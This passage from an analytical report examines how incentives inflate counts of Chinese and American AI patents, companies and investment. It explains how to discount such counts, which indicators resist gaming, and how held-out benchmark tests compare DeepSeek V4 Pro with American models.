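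Rewards for both papers and patents can also distort the results. A Chinese professor could earn credit toward promotion by publishing a result and then patenting it, using the same phrases in both documents. The method would count this as Chinese science supporting Chinese invention, even though only the professor had used the result. Excluding patents whose inventors also wrote the matching papers would show how much of China's lead comes from such pairs.

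## Counts of AI startups and investment

China has about 5.46 million AI companies by one count and 1,766 by another. The larger number, from 雷达财经's *AI发展催生大量新就业机会，人工智能相关企业国内现存超546万家* (2026), covers every active company classed as "AI-related" by Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese business registrations. The smaller is Stanford HAI's count of Chinese AI companies that were newly funded from 2013 to 2025 and raised more than $1.5 million. The two counts differ by a factor of about 3,000, far more than the severalfold differences that varying definitions of an AI patent can produce in patent counts.

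### Registered, self-described and funded companies

The loosest counts rely on the list of permitted activities that Chinese businesses register with the authorities. Adding AI to the list costs almost nothing. In December 2026, 1,592,922 active businesses listed AI application software, according to ITBear's *AI应用软件企业存量超159万家 近三年新设占比逾六成* (2026). DoNews' *AI玩具从玩具变成伙伴，现存玩具相关企业超1457万家* reports that Tianyancha also lists more than 14.57 million "toy-related" companies, about one for every hundred people in China.

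Official counts of new companies can be just as loose. China's market regulator counted 90,000 new generative AI companies in the first nine months of 2026, up 28.1 percent on a year earlier, and 170,000 new companies in humanoid robotics (林, 2026, *前三季度全国经营主体“提质向新” 生成式人工智能领域新设企业同比增长28.1%*). But an industry ministry official said that just over 400 humanoid robot models had been developed so far (闫, 2026, *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan*). Few of the 170,000 companies can therefore be building a robot, though some may sell parts or rent robots out.

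Another approach is to count companies that present themselves as AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI Buzzwords in Your Pitch Deck Will Not Cut It*, puts their share of startups at 50 percent, citing a rough figure from Carta, an American company that sells software to startups. The post also uses that figure for a share of money. *What Exactly Is an 'AI Start-Up'*, in Outlook Business, cites the startup database Tracxn's count of about 5,100 AI startups in India in February 2025. Stanford HAI counts 542 newly funded ones there since 2013.

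The Chinese government's headline count of AI companies is much lower than the registry counts. China Daily (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, counted more than 6,600 AI companies in China in June 2026, or 15 percent of the world total. CAICT has also led the drafting of two standards that define the AI sector and AI companies.

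A standard would help, because CAICT's own numbers have shifted. In October 2025, Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) reported CAICT's count for that September as over 5,300. A later CAICT report put the same month at 6,003, according to Tong's *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (2026). Growth from September 2025 to the 6,600 counted in June 2026 is 25 percent using the first figure and 10 percent using the second, so more than half of the apparent growth comes from the revision.

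| What the count includes | China | United States | US relative to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-related" registrations, August 2026 | over 5.46 million | – | – |
| Registrations for AI application software, December 2026 | 1.59 million | – | – |
| AI companies according to CAICT, September 2025 | 6,003 | 13,725 | 2.3 times |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2013–2025 (Stanford HAI) | 1,766 | 8,909 | 5.0 times |
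| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 161 | 1,953 | 12.1 times |

The American lead grows as the definition gets stricter, and in 2025 even the United Kingdom, with 172 newly funded companies, was ahead of China. Many of the Chinese companies in CAICT's count may be too weak to attract investors, but Stanford HAI's count also leaves out companies funded only by the state or their own profits, however good they are.

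Stanford HAI's count also depends partly on how companies describe themselves. Its data provider, Quid, finds AI companies by searching for keywords in company descriptions and websites, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026). A software company that has raised $2 million can therefore enter the count by adding AI keywords to its website. The $1.5 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so it has become a little easier to pass since 2013.

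The definition affects which Chinese provinces look strong. Jiangsu has the third-most "AI-related" registrations, about 419,000, but it is not among the five regions that make up over 80 percent of the industry in CAICT's figures.

### Reasons to take the label

Local governments offer AI companies direct help. Beijing and its districts issue vouchers for computing power and data, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026). Unless they can be resold, these vouchers are worth little to a company that doesn't train or run models, so they should attract fewer sham AI companies than cash would. The lower tax rate for certified high-tech firms is closer to cash, and software is one of the industries it favors.

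Officials who have to attract companies also benefit from a broad definition, because persuading an existing software firm to register as an AI firm is easier than finding a new one. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that the city's measures on AI agents, issued in July 2026, require each district to identify one priority. This isn't a quota for new firms, but Chinese cities competed on patent filings when their superiors compared them, and they would probably compete on AI companies for the same reason. Nobody seems to have estimated how many companies took the AI label because of such competition.

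The state also invests through guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return and serve government priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into Chinese companies between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. A fund manager with money set aside for AI has to find AI companies to invest in, and may not check closely whether a borderline company qualifies.

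Private investors can be just as keen on companies that claim to work on AI. In April 2026, shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose 600 percent after it vaguely announced a pivot to AI, according to Fortune (2026). The company plans to rename itself NewBird AI. HEC Paris reports that in 2019, companies labeled as AI startups could raise 15 to 50 percent more than other technology firms, or an extra $600,000 to $2 million on a $4 million round. The label may not explain all of that difference, because companies that really develop AI need more money for computing and specialists.

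### Audits and false claims

The best-known check of the "AI startup" label is *The State of AI 2019* (2019), for which the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI startups in 13 European countries. The firm found evidence that AI was material to the business in 1,580 cases, as quoted in Computing's *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI*. News reports rounded the remaining 44 percent to 40 percent.

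Third-party websites that classify companies often applied the AI label, The Quint notes, citing Forbes. MMC's result therefore doesn't support many readers' conclusion that two in five startups were lying. MMC's head of research thought most of the startups would have known how others classified them, which is a milder charge than making a false claim. "Material" was also a demanding test, since a company could use some AI without depending on it. The result is best read as the precision of the lists, meaning that 56 percent of the companies on them belonged there. MMC's figures don't show how many real AI startups the lists missed.

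The 44 percent figure is of little use for correcting a count today. In 2019, a company needed specialists to build a machine learning system, but now it can add AI to its product in an afternoon by paying for access to a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic. An audit that checked only whether companies use AI would therefore probably pass most of them, and it is harder to determine whether they developed any of it themselves.

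The only newer attempt at an audit appears to be an anonymous one from November 2025. According to TBPN Digest (2025), its author examined the network traffic of 200 startups and concluded that 73 percent were presenting rented models as their own technology. Others dispute the method, and the 200 companies can't represent a country because it is unknown how they were selected. Even if the figure were right, the companies could still be useful. A French startup that builds a good legal assistant on an American model adds to France's ability to use AI, but not to its ability to build models.

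In the United States, false claims about AI can break securities law. Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024 with selling AI capabilities they did not have. The SEC's first case against a listed company, Presto Automation, followed in January 2025. These cases concerned false statements to investors, so they do little to discourage companies from using the word "AI" loosely. Three cases are also too few to affect a national count, though they may make companies more careful in official filings.

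### Money invested

Many analysts prefer to measure investment rather than count companies, because investment is harder to fake. A company can add a line about AI to its business registration for almost nothing, but an investor who puts $5 million into a company that only pretends to develop AI will probably lose the money. According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion into Chinese ones and $5.9 billion into British ones.

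The ratio of 23 to one exaggerates the difference in resources because the Chinese figure leaves out the guidance funds. From 2013 to 2025, private investment came to $757.3 billion in the United States and $131.8 billion in China, a ratio of 5.7 to one. Adding the estimated $184 billion from the guidance funds would lower the ratio to 2.4 to one. This correction is generous because the estimate covers 2000 to 2023 and some of the money may already be in the private total. State money is also weaker evidence of a company's quality than private investment, because a fund that must serve government priorities may accept companies that private investors would reject.

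Local Chinese figures suggest that the gap has other causes too. Beijing's city government says the city's AI companies raised more than 95 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in the first half of 2026, which is more than Stanford HAI's figure for all of China in 2025. The city government also says this was over 30 percent of national financing, which implies a national total of roughly $47 billion in six months. Investment may have grown quickly in 2026, but Beijing's figure probably also includes financing that Stanford HAI doesn't count as private investment, such as share listings and state funds.

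Global totals also differ. The CAICT report that Tong describes puts worldwide AI funding at $98.3 billion for the first nine months of 2025, while Stanford HAI reports $344.7 billion of private investment for the full year. An unusually large final quarter could explain part of the gap, but differences in which companies and deals each source counts as AI probably explain more.

Investment also rises and falls with market sentiment. When valuations double, a company that sells a tenth of its shares raises twice as much money, even if its technology hasn't changed. Private AI investment worldwide fell 28 percent, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that period. It then more than tripled by 2025. A change in investment from one year to the next is therefore a poor measure of a change in capability.

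A few deals dominate the investment totals. Of 5,505 private investments in 2025, only 28 exceeded $1 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was more than three times the Chinese total for the year. This concentration is a bigger problem for estimating how many capable companies a country has than for judging who can afford to train the largest models, since OpenAI can spend the money on computing.

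Some of the money may also return to the investor. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the statistics include $10 billion of investment and $10 billion of chip sales, although no outside investor or customer has paid anything. The developer still gets the chips, so its capability increases. But the deal is poor evidence that anyone independent has confidence in the developer, because the chipmaker gets its money back as sales.

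The largest AI companies often have close ties to their suppliers. OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle are partners in the Stargate data center project, and OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years. Stanford HAI's definition of private investment covers neither the contract nor Stargate's planned spending, and an analyst who added them to the total would count some money more than once.

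Countries with large venture capital markets do well on this indicator even if their companies are no better. Investment counts toward the country where the recipient is, so Japanese money that goes to an American startup raises the American total. Japan attracted $1.1 billion in 2025, slightly less than Belgium, even though Japan's SoftBank is a partner in Stargate, which plans to spend at least $100 billion.

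Companies that pay for AI out of their own profits hardly appear in counts of startup investment. Google reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025, which no venture capital database would include. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store in January 2025, got its money from its parent, a hedge fund. A country with a few rich technology companies could therefore be much stronger in AI than its startup investment suggests.

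### Survival, revenue and paying customers

An analyst who starts from a loose count can remove companies that show no sign of real business. Survival is the easiest sign to check in China, because the registry records whether a company is still active. But an empty company can stay registered for years at little cost, so survival is a weak filter. In addition, about 981,000 of the 1.59 million businesses registered for AI application software date from 2024 or later, and few of these have had time to fail.

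China's market regulator publishes some data on company closures. Internet Info Agency's *SAMR* (2026) reports that closures rose among electric vehicle and solar companies in the first half of 2026. Similar figures for AI companies, by year of registration, would show how many last three or five years. In the United States, statistics on business closures are grouped by industry code, and no code is specific to AI, so researchers have to match lists of AI startups to company records themselves.

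Revenue is a better filter because it requires customers to pay. CAICT estimates the size of China's AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That is about 180 million yuan for each of its 6,600 companies, a plausible average for real businesses, but only about 750,000 yuan ($112,000) for each of the 1.59 million registered ones. Since large companies must account for most of the total, the typical registered business can earn only very little from AI.

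Company revenue data is incomplete in both countries. Listed companies have to publish their revenue, but most startups are not listed. Private Chinese companies file annual reports with the registry but can choose not to make their revenue public. For private American companies, analysts rely mostly on company statements and press reports, as Stanford HAI does for its figures on the leading developers. Even when a revenue figure is accurate, little of it may come from AI if the company sells mostly ordinary software.

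Chinese authorities also publish a stricter list that does not depend on revenue alone. The industry ministry gives national "little giant" status to smaller firms that specialize in a narrow field. Of the 5,300 AI companies counted in September 2025, more than 400 held this status, according to the Chinese think tank CCID's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026). Counting only these firms probably removes most empty companies, but it also leaves out the largest developers, and firms and local officials compete for the status.

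The number of independent paying customers would be the best filter of the three. A company can inflate its revenue with one large sale to an investor or a sister company, but getting 500 unrelated customers to pay and then renew is much harder to arrange. No national statistics on this seem to exist for either country. Companies and governments usually publish user numbers instead. Beijing's government, for example, reports that 382 million people a month use the Chinese chatbot Doubao, but does not say how many of them pay.

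## How to discount an inflated count

An analyst can remove empty companies from a startup count by checking each one for revenue or customers. Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of patents that way, so the usual correction is to multiply the whole count by a discount factor, an estimate of the fraction that would exist without the incentives. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide whether the question concerns a level, a trend or a share.
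2. Count the same thing in both countries.
3. Choose a discount factor.
4. Give a range for it.
5. Check whether the conclusion holds across that range.

### Level, trend or share

Discounting one country's count directly affects a comparison of how many AI patents each country receives in a year. Multiplying every year's count by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, so inflation distorts a trend only if the inflated share of the count changes over time.

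Inflation distorts a country's share of patents less than its count. By the AI Index's count, China received 74.2 percent of the world's AI patent grants in 2024. If incentives had inflated China's grants by 30 percent and nobody else's, removing the inflation would reduce China's grants from 74.2 to 57.1 for every 100 originally counted worldwide. The world total would fall from 100 to 82.9, so China's share would still be 69 percent. AI's share of China's own patents would not change if incentives had inflated AI patents and other patents equally.

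The comparison between countries also depends on the period counted. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang and colleagues count 183,302 AI grants at China's patent office in 2023 and 48,197 at the American one. For 2010 to 2023 as a whole, they count 651,629 in China and 659,504 in the United States, a US lead of 1 percent. Cutting China's total by 23 percent widens that lead to 32 percent.

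### The same thing on both sides

These are counts by patent office, and the analyst has to split them by the applicant's country before discounting them. Chinese subsidies went mostly to Chinese applicants, so a discount for subsidies should not apply to a Japanese carmaker's patents in China. The problem is larger in the US count, because foreign owners, some of them Chinese, receive about half of all US patents. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that American owners received 159,000 US patents in 2023. If 21.2 percent of them concerned AI, as in Fang and colleagues' data, American owners received about 33,700 AI patents in the US, compared with the 171,000 or so that Chinese owners received in China.

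Some datasets that appear to count patents by country actually count them by patent office. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) assigns each patent family to the office where the applicant first filed. An invention filed first at the European Patent Office and then in China counts only toward the European office's total, wherever its inventor lives.

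*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) sorts patents by the applicant's country by matching the AI Index's patents to a database of companies. It counts 220,463 AI patents from Chinese applicants and 80,371 from American applicants for 2010–2023, a ratio of 2.7 to one, but it has no applicant information for about 17 percent of the patents. Its comparison of how specialized each country is in AI is less reliable. It calculates AI's share of all patents as 1.5 percent for China and 8.6 percent for the United States, using a total of 14.65 million Chinese patents. That total probably includes utility models, because Fang and colleagues' data contain only 5.4 million invention patents granted in China over the same years. Dividing by 5.4 million instead would raise China's share to about 4 percent.

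Counting families instead of patents changes the comparison even more. The National Science Board counted about 110,000 AI patent families worldwide that received their first grant in 2024. Inventors in China accounted for 75 percent, or about 82,500, and American inventors for 7,600, a ratio of almost 11 to one. The American family count is lower than the 12,000 AI patents American inventors received at the US office alone that year, probably because one American family often contains several patents.

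### The 2023 grants after a discount

If incentives raised a count by a share s, then

corrected count = raw count ÷ (1 + s)

Dang and Motohashi estimated that subsidies raised the patent count by 30 percent. The discount factor is therefore 1 ÷ 1.3, or 0.77, which cuts the inflated count by 23 percent. Subtracting 30 percent would remove too much, because the 30 percent is a share of the smaller count that would have existed without subsidies.

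A discount of about 23 percent reduces China's 183,302 grants to about 141,000, still 2.9 times the American office's 48,197. The two counts would be equal only after a 74 percent cut, which would mean that incentives had made China's count 3.8 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

Counting only domestic owners raises China's lead over the United States from 3.8 to one to 5.1 to one, or 171,000 against 33,700. The discount then reduces China's count to about 131,000, which lowers the ratio to 3.9 to one. An analyst who made neither correction would get nearly the right ratio by luck, but one who applied only the discount would understate China's lead.

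The table applies the same calculation to the higher estimates discussed earlier.

| Incentives raised China's count by | Cut | China relative to the US, by office | China relative to the US, domestic owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 30% (Dang and Motohashi) | 23% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 160% (Li, upper figure) | 62% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 560% (Putnam and colleagues' whole gap) | 85% | 0.6 | 0.8 |

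China's lead disappears only with the figure from Putnam and colleagues, which probably includes much more than the effect of subsidies. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that China received more AI patents in 2023, but how many times more is much less certain.

The 30 percent figure comes from a different population and period, industrial firms in the years up to 2008. One difference is that universities hold many AI patents. In *Owning the Intelligence*, educational institutions are 2.9 percent of AI patent holders but hold 18.3 percent of the patents, or 75,658. Even if all of these belonged to Chinese institutions, they would make up 34 percent of China's count. If, in that case, incentives had doubled the institutions' patents and raised everyone else's by 30 percent, China's count would be cut by 32 percent instead of 23, and China's office would still have granted 2.6 times as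 many AI patents as the American one.

The American count may need a discount as well. IBM holds 9,138 of the 80,371 American AI patents, or 11 percent, so one company's filing policy can noticeably change the national total. If companies' strategic filing had inflated the American count by 10 percent, correcting both countries would put China's lead at 3.2 to one, counting by patent office, instead of the 2.9 to one that comes from correcting China alone. This correction makes sense when comparing how much each country invents, because strategic filings don't indicate extra invention, but not when isolating the effect of government incentives, because those incentives didn't prompt the filings.

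### Filters and weights

Dividing by 1.3 shrinks the total without identifying which patents are weak. An analyst can instead keep only patents that show some sign of value, or give those patents more weight. All of these methods also remove or mark down good patents.

| Method | Good patents it removes or marks down | Weak patents it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Drop utility models and ungranted applications | Useful small hardware improvements, inventions awaiting examination | Narrow patents obtained for a grant reward |
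| Keep only families protected abroad | Inventions of firms that sell at home | Foreign filings made for a subsidy |
| Weight by renewal | Young patents, good ideas that a fast-moving field has left behind | Patents renewed to help meet a target |
| Weight by foreign citations | Recent patents, work that foreigners overlook | Thin patents on topics popular abroad |

Dropping utility models and ungranted applications is the easiest of these, and Fang and colleagues already do it in their counts. It cannot replace the discount, because subsidies also increased the number of granted patents, as applicants narrowed their claims to get them approved. Dang and Motohashi measured the narrowing by counting the nouns in each claim, since more nouns usually mean more conditions. Leaving out ungranted applications also undercounts a young field. The number of generative AI patent families published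 each year doubled between 2024 and 2025, and examiners cannot yet have decided on many of the newest inventions.

### Patents protected abroad

WIPO considers patent families with foreign filings more suitable for comparing countries than families in general, though the data can be delayed by up to three years. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters for patents in all fields. It combines WIPO's statistics on families and foreign filings with WIPO's *International patent applications by origin (PCT System)*.

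| Patents in all fields | China | United States | China relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent families, 2022 | about 1.5 million | about 148,000 | 10 |
| Families with foreign filings, 2020–2021 | about 100,000 | 165,570 | 0.6 |
| Applications filed abroad, 2024 | 123,714 | 231,536 | 0.5 |
| PCT applications, 2025 (estimate) | 73,718 | 52,617 | 1.4 |

Counting only patent families with foreign filings cuts China's count relative to the American one by about 94 percent, which is more than the highest estimate of inflation. Many of the patents this removes probably belong to firms that have no business abroad. The size of the home market also makes a large difference. In the Netherlands, 70 percent of patent families cover at least two patent offices, compared with 3.3 percent in China, and Dutch inventions are unlikely to be 20 times as likely to be worth protecting.

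Foreign filings were subsidized too. Ye reported in *Chinese government subsidies fuel surge in patents* (2020) that the maximum subsidy was 20 million yuan for PCT filings and 2 million for domestic patents, though these amounts look far too large to be payments for a single application. Chinese PCT applications have still grown since the government began withdrawing subsidies. They rose 25 percent, from 58,990 in 2019 to 73,718 in 2025, while American ones fell 9 percent. Most of these filings therefore seem to have had a purpose other than collecting subsidies, though China allowed limited rewards for granted foreign patents until 2025.

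No current count of AI inventions patented abroad seems to exist for the two countries. WIPO counts 3,297 generative AI families published in at least two jurisdictions in 2025, up from 1,931 in 2023, but does not break them down by country. The National Science Board counts AI families by country, but includes inventions patented only at home.

Combining two sources gives a rough estimate of how many AI inventions each country seeks to protect abroad. WIPO's figures for all fields imply that about 56 percent of American patent families and 3.3 percent of Chinese ones include foreign filings. Applying these percentages to the National Science Board's counts of AI families for 2024 gives about 4,300 American and 2,700 Chinese inventions. The two countries would be level if 5.2 percent of Chinese AI families included foreign filings instead of 3.3 percent, which is quite possible, since AI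 may be more international than the average field. The estimate is too rough to show which country is ahead, but it suggests that China's 11-to-one lead in AI families disappears on this measure.

### Renewals and foreign citations

Weighting by renewal doesn't work yet for patents granted in 2023, because most of their owners have faced few renewal decisions. It also suits AI poorly because methods go out of fashion quickly. In 2023, the largest category of generative AI patents covered generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other. WIPO counted 2,370 new families on them that year and 881 on large language models. Two years later, there were 5,245 on adversarial networks and over 14,100 on large language models. An owner could reasonably stop paying for an early patent on adversarial networks even if many later inventors had built on it.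 Meanwhile, China's target for high-value patents counts only patents in force, which gives local officials a reason to want weak ones renewed.

Weighting patents by citations has a large effect on China's count. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that AI patents average 1.90 citations for Chinese organizations, 3.12 for South Korean, 6.12 for German and 6.26 for Japanese ones. Multiplying these averages by the patent counts in *Owning the Intelligence* reduces the ratio of China's total to Japan's from 6.1 to 1.8. This is only an illustration, because the two datasets cover different patents, and older patents have had more time to collect citations. If the averages include domestic citations, as citation counts usually do, counting only foreign citations would probably shrink China's lead further.

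Counting only foreign citations avoids the inflation from Chinese patents citing each other, but it also overlooks good work. *Owning the Intelligence* finds that both Chinese and American AI patents get most of their citations from their own country. Subject matter is unlikely to explain this, since the two countries' AI patents overlap by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study points to language, familiarity and professional networks. An American inventor who doesn't read Chinese may miss a useful Chinese patent, and a weight based on foreign citations would then undervalue it.

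Another approach is to count only the most-cited patents. According to the National Science Board, 1.73 percent of American inventors' AI patent families from 2021 were among the top 1 percent by citations, down from 2.74 percent for 2010. If the 2021 rate held for the 7,600 American families of 2024, about 130 would be in the top group. China, with 82,500 families, would match that number at a rate of 0.16 percent, about a sixth of the world average. A country with enough patents can therefore do well even on a selective measure. This one also counts domestic citations.

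An analyst can also divide a count of granted patents by 1.3, a cut of 23 percent, because Dang and Motohashi's estimate applies to grants. But a count of patents protected abroad has probably already lost most of its subsidized domestic filings, so making the same cut there would correct for them twice.

### What the correction does to a ranking

Suppose a ranking gives 100 points to the country with the most AI patents and scores the others in proportion. On the 2023 counts by office, China scores 100 and the United States 26. After the 23 percent discount, China still scores 100 and the United States rises to 34. If patents make up 10 percent of the ranking, the American total rises by 0.8 points. The correction can therefore change the order of the two countries only if China led by less than 0.8 points.

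The weight of the patent indicator can matter much more. In this made-up example, the United States averages 80 points on the other indicators and China 75.

| How the ranking treats patents | China's total | US total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count, 10% weight | 77.5 | 74.6 | China |
| Discounted count, 10% weight | 77.5 | 75.4 | China |
| Raw count, 5% weight | 76.3 | 77.3 | United States |
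| Patents left out | 75.0 | 80.0 | United States |

Discounting the patent count leaves China in first place, but halving the weight on patents or leaving them out puts the United States ahead. Changing what the ranking counts can have an even larger effect. If it counted AI patent families protected abroad, the United States would score 100 on patents and China a little over 60, based on the rough estimate of those families. At a weight of 10 percent, that would shift the gap between their totals by about 11 points in favor of the United States, compared with 0.8 for the discount.

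People who build rankings often choose weights by judgment, as the AI Index team did, and data on subsidies can't show whether patents should have a weight of 5 or 10 percent. Carefully discounting the patent count can make such a ranking look more exact than it is. Publishing the totals with and without the patent indicator is more useful, because readers can then see whether the order of countries depends on it.

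### Different years need different discounts

A discount should match the incentives at the time of filing, which can be years before the grant. In Chen and colleagues' data, the average time from filing to grant is 966 days, so a typical Chinese patent granted in 2023 was filed in late 2020 or early 2021, before local governments had to stop paying for applications. A discount for filing subsidies therefore suits patents granted in 2023 better than those granted in 2026.

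Applying the same 23 percent discount to recent filings would be hard to defend. Xinhua reported that applicants from China filed 1.9 million patent applications in 2025. The discount would remove about 440,000 of them, even though local governments were no longer supposed to reward applications or grants that year. Some discount is probably still needed, because tax breaks and promotions still gave people reasons to file.

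Using one discount for all years also hides any change in how inflated the count is. Domestic applications for invention patents in China rose by 32 percent between 2020 and 2025, and dividing both years' counts by 1.3 leaves that growth unchanged. If inflation had fallen from 30 to 15 percent as subsidies ended, underlying applications would have grown by 49 percent. If inflation had instead risen from 15 to 30 percent because new targets replaced the subsidies, they would have grown by only 17 percent.

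Inflation in AI patents could have risen while inflation in patents overall fell, because AI is one of the fields that count toward China's high-value patent target. Until someone measures this, an analyst studying growth should use a separate range for each year and accept that the result may be too wide to show whether growth sped up or slowed down.

### A discounted count is still a patent count

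The discount leaves roughly 131,000 patents, an estimate of how many AI patents Chinese owners would have received in 2023 without subsidies. This total includes patents on important methods and patents on cooling-fan controllers, but doesn't show how many there are of each. Two countries with equal discounted counts could also differ greatly in their ability to build AI systems, for example because only one has enough advanced chips.

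A discount also can't account for inventions that a company keeps secret. SoftBank owns the most generative AI patents, and cutting its count of patent families by 23 percent would still leave more than 60 times as many as OpenAI's 35 patent filings. Yet SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest financial backers, according to WIPO.

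## Which indicators hold up when they are gamed

Even a perfectly discounted patent count covers only what inventors chose to disclose, so analysts need other indicators to judge how well a country can build AI. Four questions help in choosing them. How hard is it to raise the number without raising capability? Who measures it, an outsider or the company or government that wants to look good? Does anyone gain when it changes? How directly does it measure capability?

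The cost of faking matters only in relation to the reward. Gaming an indicator pays when

reward > cost of faking + expected penalty

An indicator that is cheap to fake can therefore be reliable as long as nobody cares about it.

The table applies the four questions to some of the indicators discussed so far and to several new ones. The ratings are rough.

| Indicator | Cost of faking | Who measures it | Who gains from a change | Closeness to capability |
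|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | Low | Patent offices, before examining them | Applicants, officials | Distant |
| Patents protected abroad | Fairly high | Foreign patent offices | Applicants, where rewards remain | Distant |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | High | Citation databases | Authors, universities | Research only |
| Venture investment | High | Private databases | Founders, fund managers | An input |
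| Scores on public benchmarks | Low | Often the developer | Developers | Close |
| Scores on held-out tests | High | Outside testers | Developers | Close |
| AI chips and data centers | Very high to fake, lower to hide | Mostly outside estimators | Buyers, who may gain by hiding them | An input |
| Developers' revenue | High | Auditors, for listed companies | Founders, investors | Shows usefulness |
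| Licensing income from abroad | High | Government statisticians | Few people directly | Distant, covers all fields |
| Where leading researchers work | Fairly high | Outside researchers | Universities, officials who recruit | An input |
| Perplexity | Low to look worse | The developer | Developers, under a limit | Covers only part of training |

Held-out tests resist gaming best. They measure something close to capability, and a developer that has not seen the questions mostly has to build a better model to raise its score.

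### Public benchmarks and held-out tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When the tasks are public, a developer can train a model on them, either deliberately or by accident because copies on the web ended up in the training data. The developer can also report only the benchmarks on which its model does well.

Public benchmarks become less informative as models improve, even without gaming. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without gaming the test. Near that ceiling, better and worse models get almost the same score.

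The most detailed test of a Chinese model is the April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body (CAISI, 2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Percentage of tasks solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
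|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language), held out | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), held out | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Average of six other tests in coding, science and mathematics | 88 | 87 | 92 |

DeepSeek's model trails Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on the two held-out tests but matches it on the other six. Training for familiar tests would produce this pattern, but the six tests are also so easy for these models that they compress every difference. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by about 17 points on the held-out tests and by fewer than 5 on the six. If DeepSeek's gap shrank by the same proportion, its model would still be 4 or 5 points behind Opus on the six tests, but it is slightly ahead. The rest of the discrepancy could come from gaming, real strength in mathematics or chance.

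Some of the gap also depends on the kind of task. DeepSeek's model trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the hacking test, even though CAISI does not list that test as held out, since it draws on challenges from a university's training platform.

CAISI combines the results with a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On this scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

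This result depends partly on CAISI's weighting, which counts five subject areas equally even though two of them each contain only one of the nine tests in this evaluation. The three tests on which DeepSeek's model did worst would therefore carry half the weight, although they are a third of the tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It has no stake in DeepSeek, but it is part of a government that is competing with China.

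*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds a similar difference with other data. It compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. For each of 17 benchmarks, it measures how long after the first closed model an open model reached the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Open models most recently trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gaps are about the same for Chinese open models alone.

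Public benchmarks therefore seem to understate the gap by nearly half. The private results are also biased. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which occasionally run them badly, and OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark. Both would make the gap look too large. But developers can train on the *kinds* of tasks in private tests without seeing the questions, so the gap in everyday work could be larger than either figure.

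### One model, two scores

Even a test run by outsiders needs a standard setup, the software that connects the model to the task. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like environments, and a model has to work out their rules by acting in them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes results from the test's organizer, ARC Prize, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3 percent with the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. Astra is therefore 21 points ahead of Fable or about 9 points behind, depending on which Astra score an analyst uses.

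The adapted score is a real measure of what the model can do under good conditions, and a company that builds its own software around the model will get that performance. But only the standard score is comparable with Fable's. An analyst who compared tuned American models with Chinese models on default settings would exaggerate the American lead.

### How far behind Chinese models are

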